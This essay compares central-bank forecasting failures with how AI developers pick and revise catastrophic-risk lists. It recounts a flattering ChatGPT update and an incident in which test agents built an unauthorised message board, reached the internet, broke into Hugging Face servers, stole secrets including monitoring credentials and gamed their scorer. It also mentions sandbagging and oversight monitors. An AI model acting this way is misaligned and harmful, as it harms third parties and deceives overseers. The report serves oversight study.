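COMPASS had no detailed financial sector either, although the Bank published its description of the model in 2013, five years after the crisis. Staff analysed credit spreads and asset prices in a separate model of households, companies and banks. By the time of the review, they no longer used COMPASS to predict the effects of interest-rate changes, and used it mainly to combine other models' results with human judgement. Central banks' continued use of DSGE models is therefore weaker evidence of their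 value than Christiano and colleagues suggest.

Working around the main model also caused problems. Bernanke found out-of-date software, results that staff had to transfer between models by hand, and makeshift fixes that had piled up over the years. Staff had little time left to run alternative scenarios or learn from their errors. They made each forecast by slightly changing the previous one. The committee that sets interest rates had noticed that inflation was feeding into wages more strongly than the models implied, and had adjusted the forecasts accordingly. Bernanke supports the use of judgement, but warns that constantly needing such corrections may be a sign of a fault in the model.

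The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) tries to separate bad luck from bad modelling by rerunning the August 2021 forecast with the energy prices that actually followed. This removes about 4 points, or half, of the peak error. The original forecast relied on market prices for gas that turned out to be 77 per cent too low by the third quarter of 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which no economic model could have predicted. Other global factors account for most of the remaining error at the peak. The rerun used a later version of COMPASS that includes energy, so it shows what the Bank could have forecast with both the right prices and a better model.

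The failure to forecast how slowly inflation would fall after its peak is harder to excuse. The Bank of England acknowledges that the external shocks can't fully account for the slow decline, and that its medium-term forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low. It suggests that high inflation fed back into wages, and that firms and workers may have changed how they set prices and pay. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* argues that the Bank probably relied too heavily on the assumption that expectations were anchored, meaning that people would go on expecting low inflation.

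A simplified example shows the effect of that assumption. Suppose inflation equals expected inflation plus a shock, and energy prices add 8 points in the first year and nothing afterwards. If people always expect 2 per cent, inflation is 10 per cent in the first year and 2 per cent from then on. If they instead expect the average of 2 per cent and the previous year's inflation, inflation is 10 per cent, then 6, then 4. A forecaster who knew the energy shock exactly but assumed fixed expectations would predict the peak correctly, but their forecasts for the next two years would be much too low. The Bank's errors roughly followed this pattern, although a tight labour market or further shocks could also produce it.

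Bernanke proposes using forecast errors to test for groupthink. Errors caused by unpredictable energy prices are no sign of it, but errors that persist because nobody corrects the models could be. By this standard, the half of the peak error due to energy prices is not a sign of groupthink, but the repeated underestimates of inflation afterwards are at least grounds for suspicion. They don't prove it, because the statistical models the Bank used for comparison also tended to forecast too little inflation. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024) judge the Bank more harshly in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, saying that Bernanke's diplomatic language exposes "some deep-seated failings" and that the report should mark a major change of course.

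The repairs made after 2008 mostly addressed finance, so they unsurprisingly did little to help forecasters with gas prices and wages. Economists already knew about the mechanisms behind this surprise, since an oil shock had fed into wages and expectations in the 1970s, well before most of the DSGE literature existed. The main model left out or simplified these mechanisms after a long period in which they had seemed to matter little, as had happened with finance before 2008.

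### What central banks use now

Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England replace COMPASS or thoroughly revamp it. His checklist for the new framework included detailed models of finance, housing and energy, and expectations that can drift from the inflation target. The Bank chose to revamp. *Decompositions, forecasts and scenarios from an estimated DSGE model for the UK* (Albuquerque, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of COMPASS with imported energy and a wider range of shocks. In January 2026 this was still the central framework for the Bank's medium-term forecasts, used alongside more specialised models.

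Other central banks have made different choices. When Bernanke compared them in 2024, the central banks of Norway and New Zealand used DSGE models as their main models. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada relied on semi-structural models, which follow economic theory less strictly in order to fit the data better. Several banks used DSGE models mainly to check the results of another model. All of them combined their models with a good deal of judgement.

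The evidence that the newer models forecast better is thin. The Bank of England ran the new COMPASS mechanically on the data available at each forecast since 2015. Its inflation errors were about as large as those of the published forecasts one year ahead, and about 10 per cent smaller two and three years ahead. But the modellers had seen the energy shock before they added energy to the model. A simple statistical model that predicts inflation only from its own past did about 20 per cent worse than the Bank's published forecasts one year ahead and equally well after that. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts, despite large errors, remained accurate relative to common benchmarks. The benchmarks did badly too, so this is only weak evidence that the Bank forecasts well.

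The larger change is in how the Bank uses its forecast. The published forecast used to represent the interest-rate committee's best collective judgement. It is now a projection that a majority of members consider a reasonable baseline, and the committee looks at alternative scenarios and interest-rate paths alongside it. In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) argues that the central forecast will still be central to the committee's work.

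The scenarios come from several models. Lloyd, Moreira and Zacek (2026) report in *The second Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum* that the Bank has built a HANK model of the British economy, which includes housing, balance sheets and households that differ from one another. In November 2025, staff used it for a scenario of weaker demand. The model includes much of what the models of 2007 left out, but when the Bank presented it at the forum, the suggested improvements included adding energy prices.

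## How do AI developers and governments choose which risks to include?

Macroeconomists chose the parts of their models largely by how well each part helped match past data. AI developers can't choose which catastrophic risks to include this way, because most of the catastrophes they worry about have never happened. Some developers have therefore published criteria for deciding which risks to test for and guard against, and governments have drawn up their own lists of risks.

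The clearest criteria are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI puts a capability on its main list only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

These criteria come from version 2 of the framework, which dates from April 2025 and still appears to be in force. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would develop the framework further. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was already under way. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for models it released in November, still uses the same three main categories, and no new version of the framework seems to have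 appeared by early December.

### How the five tests work

Suppose a new model can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls power stations. A small criminal gang could use it to black out a large region for two weeks in winter, and 3,000 people would die.

To call this risk plausible, OpenAI must be able to identify a causal pathway from the capability to the harm. In this case, the gang gets hold of the model, the model breaks into the control systems, the stations shut down, and heating and hospitals fail. The test is fairly easy to pass because it doesn't require a probability, but a risk can't pass if nobody has thought of the mechanism behind it.

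A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests whose results closely track the potential for harm. In this case, it could have the model try to break into copies of the control software and count how often it succeeds.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The blackout meets this threshold, but a blackout that killed 300 people and did modest economic damage would not.

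"Net new" means that nobody could cause the same outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline. The comparison also considers who causes the harm, on what scale and at what cost. A hostile state might have managed such a blackout in 2021, but a small gang could not, so the risk of a gang causing one counts as new. If OpenAI compared each model with whatever was on the market that day instead of with 2021 tools, a danger would stop counting as new as soon as a competitor released a similar model.

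Finally, the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy. The blackout meets this criterion because its effects begin within hours.

### A slow risk that drops out

In another hypothetical case, hospitals gradually let AI systems make most diagnoses. Junior doctors get less practice, and after some years few doctors can tell when a system is wrong. Errors that an experienced doctor would once have caught kill 500 people a year in one country, or 5,000 over ten years, which is more than die in the blackout.

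This risk is plausible, since anyone can follow the steps. It is severe if OpenAI counts the deaths over several years, and the framework's definition sets no time limit. It is probably also net new, because hospitals could not have relied on AI to this extent in 2021.

The risk that doctors will rely too heavily on a diagnostic model fails the measurability test. A developer can measure how often the model diagnoses correctly, but a higher score does not mean a lower risk, because doctors may stop checking a model that is nearly always right. The risk depends on how hospitals train and supervise their staff, which a test of the model can't measure.

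The risk also doesn't meet the requirement that it be instantaneous or irremediable. The deaths occur one at a time across many hospitals, and better training could restore the lost skills, even if that took a decade. The risk would therefore stay off the list even if there were a good way to measure it.

Leaving this risk out is an error if including it would change a decision, which is the same standard used for other omissions. OpenAI would be unlikely to withhold a good diagnostic model because doctors might come to depend on it, but it could ask hospitals to report errors that doctors missed, or advise them to have doctors diagnose some cases unaided. Including the risk could therefore change OpenAI's decisions, though hospitals and health ministries have much more control over the outcome than OpenAI does.

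### Tracked and research categories

OpenAI currently tracks three areas that meet its criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It sets two thresholds in each. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability opens up a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides.

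Below the tracked risks are research categories, for which OpenAI commits to developing threat models and better tests, and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. Some are included because nobody can yet measure them rigorously, and others because they could undermine the safeguards against tracked risks, even though they do no direct harm. One of the latter is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, which could hide that it had crossed a threshold. The remaining research categories are long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, autonomous replication and adaptation (a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources), and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

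OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research list in 2025. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that a weapon also requires material and equipment that are hard to get. Few harms are more severe than a nuclear explosion, so severity alone does not get a risk onto the main list.

A research category can still affect a release. If a model has High or Critical capability in a tracked category and can also carry out long tasks without human direction, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. The distinction between tracked and research categories therefore matters less for risks that make a tracked danger worse. A research category unconnected to any tracked danger has less influence, because reaching a particular capability level in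 it does not automatically require a safeguard.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category until April 2025, when it removed the category, arguing that many of the problems require society-level solutions and that the risks did not fit its criteria for inclusion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other ways of handling them: the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

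Fortune (2025) reported that some critics had singled out this change. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue rather than a core risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular use, and accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Overall, though, he was happy that the company had updated the framework.

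OpenAI did not say which of the five tests persuasion fails, but measurability and severity seem the most likely. A researcher can show a model's arguments to volunteers and count how many change their minds, but if 5 in 100 do, nobody knows how to convert that figure into deaths or dollars. Persuasion might also fail the "net new" test, because propagandists ran influence operations long before 2021. However, AI may now let a few people do what used to take hundreds, which could be enough to make the risk net new.

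The exclusion of persuasion thus follows fairly naturally from the tests. But OpenAI introduced the tests in the same version that dropped persuasion, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose them neutrally or to produce the list it wanted. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped inform the tests, which makes it less likely that they were designed to exclude persuasion.

### What the other frameworks include

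A year later, legal requirements led OpenAI to address manipulation again. On 28 May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet new rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and influence operations. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

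OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risks, though. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for those three, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It also defines three tiers of capability for each of them but none for manipulation, which it thinks may be better addressed by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. Although the law has put manipulation back on a list of risks, no test result for it would stop a release.

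The two OpenAI documents also set different thresholds for harm. The governance framework uses roughly the same one as California's law, more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would meet that threshold but fall short of the thousands in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI applies the governance framework mainly to models it has released, and to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

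The EU's code of practice lists the same four risks, and every signatory has to assess them. Signatories must also consider what other systemic risks a model could pose, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This wider duty can cover slow or diffuse harms, but each company judges for itself whether a risk is systemic.

Among the developers, Google DeepMind covered the broadest range of risks in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that it was the only one of twelve companies to cover all four of cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. The company also examined loss of control in the form of instrumental reasoning, which is roughly a model's ability to work out intermediate steps towards a goal of its own.

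Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by the end of May. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), its thresholds include ones for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. The company now also publishes reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models, instead of looking only at one new model at a time.

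Small changes of wording can decide what such a policy covers. Version 3.0 set the AI research threshold at compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. If AI let researchers write code twice as fast but a chip shortage held overall progress to a 20 per cent gain, the threshold would be crossed only on the first reading. Earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic had amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model. Before this change, which Anthropic announced, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence.

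China's approach is much broader. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and derivative risks to society, the environment, culture and ethics, including a possible loss of human control. Its entries range from poorly labelled training data to an agent that launches a cyberattack on its own while pursuing a legitimate task. It also lists the risk that other countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which matters more to a government than to an American developer.

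| Framework | Main risks named | How a risk gets in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | It must pass all five tests |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | OpenAI assesses severe harm, with legal requirements in mind |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 | Include chemical and biological weapons; accelerated AI research | Anthropic sets thresholds to match its threat models |
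| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; automated AI research | Google DeepMind gives little or no reason for what it excludes |
| EU code of practice | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The code names four, and signatories must consider others |
| TC260, Framework 3.0 | Inherent, application and derivative risks | TC260 lists risks widely, then grades them |

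OpenAI uses its tests to decide which risks to list, whereas TC260 lists risks first and then grades them by where people use the AI, how capable it is and how widely they use it. The slow loss of medical skill would probably fit easily under TC260's derivative risks. Whether anyone would act on it is less certain, because it would be one of dozens of entries.

The companies' lists overlap a good deal, and every list in the table includes chemical and biological weapons. This agreement is only weak evidence that the lists are complete, because developers borrow from one another's frameworks, as OpenAI did from Meta's.

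### The case for a short list

A developer with a short list of risks can test each one thoroughly, which it could hardly do for fifty. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company assessed Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra got a perfect score on a standard test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than an earlier model did, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests run by experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

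A short list is also easier to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to a million dollars each time the developer violates its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A regulator can check whether a company ran a cybersecurity test before a release. Proving that the company thought too little about how doctors learn would be much harder, and a company that could be fined over such a vague duty might promise less.

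Covering more risks can also take more computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it monitors. If five more risks each needed separate monitoring that used the same amount of computing, the total would be more than double what the work alone requires, although in practice one system could probably watch for several risks. OpenAI also says it set a high threshold for severity so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

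These are good reasons to keep the list of formally tested risks short, but weaker reasons to take only measurable risks seriously, because a risk that is measurable today may not stay so. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic did not drop the risk. It had already committed to writing a report on the danger of sabotage for each future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. A developer could write a similar report on a slow risk that has never had a good test.

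### How well do developers justify what they leave out?

A short list of risks is easier to trust if the developer explains its exclusions and keeps looking for risks it has missed. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, checked for both in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In December 2025 they assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject, 10 if it barely acknowledged it, 25 if it partly addressed it, and so on up to 100. Two researchers divided the criteria by subject and gave the initial scores, which two others reviewed. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

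The overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. They look low partly because SaferAI compared a young industry with industries that have had decades of practice. A company that matched its highest-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored only 54 per cent.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored above 10 per cent for justifying their exclusions. Most companies did not explain why they had left out risks such as harmful manipulation. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for inclusion but did not show how the excluded categories failed to meet them, and OpenAI's account of persuasion has this gap. Cohere said it left out nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because research on their likelihood is still immature. But immature research is a reason to be unsure how large a risk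 is, not evidence that it is small.

The results for unknown risks were worse. All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10 per cent, because none committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, might reveal some, and NVIDIA said that it might test for "emerging risks". OpenAI had once gone further, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta published in December 2023, which included a process for identifying unknown categories of catastrophic risk.

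These scores cover only the commitments in companies' frameworks, and a company may search for new risks without saying so there. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, which SaferAI did not count. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's relatively good result on exclusions. The finding on unknown risks is harder to dispute, because only a large scoring error could have hidden a serious commitment by any of the twelve companies.

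The assessment predates both Anthropic's version 3 and OpenAI's governance framework. In its framework, OpenAI says that it uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify systemic risks, drawing on its own research and on advice from outside experts, industry bodies and governments. Through these processes, it arrived at the same four categories that the EU code already named.

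## How have surprises changed AI threat models so far?

Two surprises give the best evidence so far of how developers revise their threat models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other developers then reported similar incidents of their own.

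A developer can respond to a surprise by adding a mechanism to its threat model, changing its estimate of a risk, or strengthening a safeguard. Strengthening the safeguard is enough if the threat model already covered the mechanism and only the safeguard failed. If the threat model lacked the mechanism, a developer that only repairs the safeguard has little reason to look for the same problem elsewhere.

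### The chatbot that agreed too much

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, ten days after publishing the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The new version had no category for flattery and had dropped the one for persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the removal as OpenAI no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Keeping the persuasion category might have made no difference, because it covered convincing people to change their beliefs, and a flattering model mostly confirms the beliefs they already have.

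The update therefore had to pass only OpenAI's ordinary release checks. These included automated tests, hands-on trials by expert testers, and A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with everyone else's. According to OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2025), the automated tests generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off".

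OpenAI later explained why none of these checks caught the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, for some time. But OpenAI had not explicitly asked its hands-on testers to look for it, and some of them were more worried about changes in tone and style. No pre-release test measured it either. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

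The good A/B test results that reassured OpenAI may even have been weak evidence that the update flattered users, since people tend to like being agreed with. Suppose an update that flatters users has a 90 per cent chance of doing well in such a test, and a harmless update has a 60 per cent chance. A good result then multiplies the odds that an update flatters users by 1.5. If one update in ten flatters users, a good result raises the probability from 10 to about 14 per cent.

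OpenAI released an update that had good test results even though a few experts felt uneasy about it. Willison considers this the biggest mistake of the episode. Whether it was a mistake at the time depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. A company that held back everything an expert disliked would release very little. But OpenAI could have investigated the unease, for example by having testers pose as users about to make a bad decision. A few days of such conversations would probably have exposed the problem.

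Users exposed the problem instead. OpenAI first changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, then withdrew the update within days of its release. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company said it had put too much emphasis on short-term user feedback. The mechanism in this explanation is that users approve of answers that agree with them, so training on their approval makes the model more agreeable, and the model then encourages someone who wants to, say, stop taking their medicine.

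After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, so a future update could fail for being too agreeable.

### From flattery to emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that in a given week 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

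The figures measure how many users were in distress or unusually attached, not how many ChatGPT had harmed. ChatGPT has so many users that a large number would be in distress whatever the model did, and it may have helped some of them. The model would have harmed 12,000 people in a week if it made things worse for one in 100 of the 1.2 million attached users, and 120 if it did so for one in 10,000. To narrow that range, researchers would have to compare similar people who used more and less agreeable models.

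OpenAI nevertheless did not wait for such evidence. It announced in the same publication that it would add emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests for future models. In May it had described emotional reliance as a research topic outside the release process, so a mechanism it already knew about moved into the tests only after about six months and a public failure.

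OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risk did not change. Emotional reliance is neither a tracked nor a research category, and it would probably fail several of the five tests for inclusion because the harm is gradual and hard to measure. OpenAI's later governance framework covers harmful manipulation, but mainly as election interference and influence operations.

Leaving emotional reliance out of that framework matters less if a bad result on the standard tests can stop a release. But while OpenAI has committed to particular safeguards when a model reaches a set level in a tracked category, it seems to have more freedom to weigh a bad result on those standard tests against other considerations, as it did with its testers' unease in April 2025.

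### What OpenAI's rules said about testing

The framework came closer to covering the mechanism behind the Hugging Face incident. Cybersecurity was a tracked category, and OpenAI had tested its models' hacking abilities for years. However, OpenAI required safeguards only before releasing a High-capability model or while developing a Critical one. The model mainly responsible for the incident was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had not classed as Critical, so neither requirement applied.

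The framework treated tests as a way to measure danger and focused much less on the possibility that a test could cause harm. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, to find out the most a model could do. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep the models off the internet and, in most cases, away from one another.

OpenAI had already considered that a model might act on its own, since its research categories included long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. It had also known about reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in an unintended way, for about a decade. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an early example, a game-playing agent that kept circling to hit the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. But the framework had no rule connecting these known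 behaviours to the company's own tests.

### The signs in May and June

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what the company noticed before the break-in and what it did. The first signs appeared during training. On 12 May an agent that could not find a file left a note on a shared service, asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found the notes and began leaving their own, which turned the service into an unauthorised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission.

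| When | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the incident in July |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
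| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service | They removed the agents' access and rebuilt the service; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |

By 5 July at least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, yet the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the event as a compromised server, and their response was reasonable for that problem. They closed the known route in, removed the stolen access and told the software's developer about the flaw. But they did not change the agents' behaviour, and on 8 July the agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet.

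OpenAI says this type of behaviour does not always fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents. Security staff look for intruders, and here there were none. Alignment researchers, who study whether models do what people intend, might have recognised the behaviour, but they may not have received the alerts. The failure resembles the one at the IMF, where one department's report described risks that another's did not mention.

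The purpose of the test helps explain the decision of 27 June. OpenAI had asked the agents to find and exploit software flaws, so activity that looked like hacking was expected, and an alert about it was weak evidence that anything had gone wrong. The message board was much stronger evidence, because agents with separate tasks had no authorised reason to communicate. Pausing one test would also have been a minor disruption compared with the Hugging Face intrusion, which began two weeks after the decision.

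OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much blame it deserves. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the accompanying post, published the same day, says "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the technical report's version. Outsiders cannot check either judgement very well, because the independent researchers OpenAI invited in did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or the company's response.

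### The break-in

Those researchers, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the new message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Because there was so much material, the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They describe those agents as often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall scale.

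Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI stopped the tests only after a new internal alert on 19 July, and connected them with the break-in on 20 July. By then agents had also got into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

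The agents were trying to pass the test, which had 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93 per cent were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many already had answers that would have passed, but they acted on the false assumption that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

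Training had probably encouraged this behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did. Some training tasks were broken, so models could not finish them with the intended tools, but they sometimes found another way and received the reward anyway. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but got hold of the original and copied it. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as the run went on.

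The causal chain therefore began well before the test. Broken tasks led agents to improvise, rewards made improvising more common, and the researchers then gave the resulting model unsolvable problems, a lot of time and few safeguards. OpenAI knew about most of these links separately, but in its threat model it apparently gave too little weight to what would happen when they combined. The Deepwater Horizon blowout also resulted from a combination of failures.

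### Safeguards that existed but were not running

OpenAI already had a system that could have caught the agents. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and the company used other models to check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It monitored many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents this way because it considered them the riskiest. It did not run the monitors on the cybersecurity tests involved in the incident.

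OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at spotting this type of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the estimate doesn't show that it would catch an unfamiliar incident. The Bank of England's rerun of its 2021 forecast had the same weakness, because it used a model that had since gained an energy sector.

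Another of OpenAI's experiments suggests that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when researchers repeated the cybersecurity test with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This creates a dilemma for testers, because they would learn less about what a criminal could do without the safeguards if they tested the model with all of them running.

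### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the research model and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

The surprise was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI had also found early evidence that Astra, a different model, might have Critical cybersecurity capability, a level at which its framework already required safeguards during development. OpenAI had earlier paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Some of what looks like a revision was therefore OpenAI applying its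 existing framework to Astra, and nobody outside the company can say how much OpenAI would have changed without the break-in.

The largest practical change was to monitoring. OpenAI now requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident, uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, it also covers all other tool use. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it covers, and a company would be unlikely to devote that much to a risk it considered negligible.

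OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. This reverses the default on 27 June, when responders needed a reason to stop the test. The new rule is probably the most useful change for dealing with mechanisms nobody fully understands, because responders can act before they know what is going on. It still depends on an alert, though, and the monitors look mainly for recognised types of misbehaviour, such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards.

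Most of these measures are stronger safeguards, as are the new isolation requirements for research computers. The changes to training go further because they address a cause. OpenAI is extending its graders to judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and to reward models that recognise a broken task and stop safely. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, whose influence on one another helped the attack grow.

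In its technical report, OpenAI also explicitly revises a threat model. It advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated cyber operations need continuous human direction or are limited by human attention and coordination. This adds a mechanism, because defenders who accept the advice must prepare for attacks that no person ordered. However, the advice is for organisations in general and is not part of the rules OpenAI has set for itself.

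### The framework that has not changed yet

By early December, three and a half months after promising to bring the new safeguards together in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had apparently still not published a new version. Most of the current version dates from 2023, according to Axios. A careful revision may well take that long. The Bank of England, for example, was still rebuilding its main model years after the forecasts that had exposed its weaknesses.

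The delay matters because OpenAI announced the monitoring requirements in posts and reports, where they are easier to abandon than in a published framework that California can enforce with fines. If OpenAI stopped the monitoring next year because it cost too much, the company might not be violating anything unless its framework required the monitoring by then.

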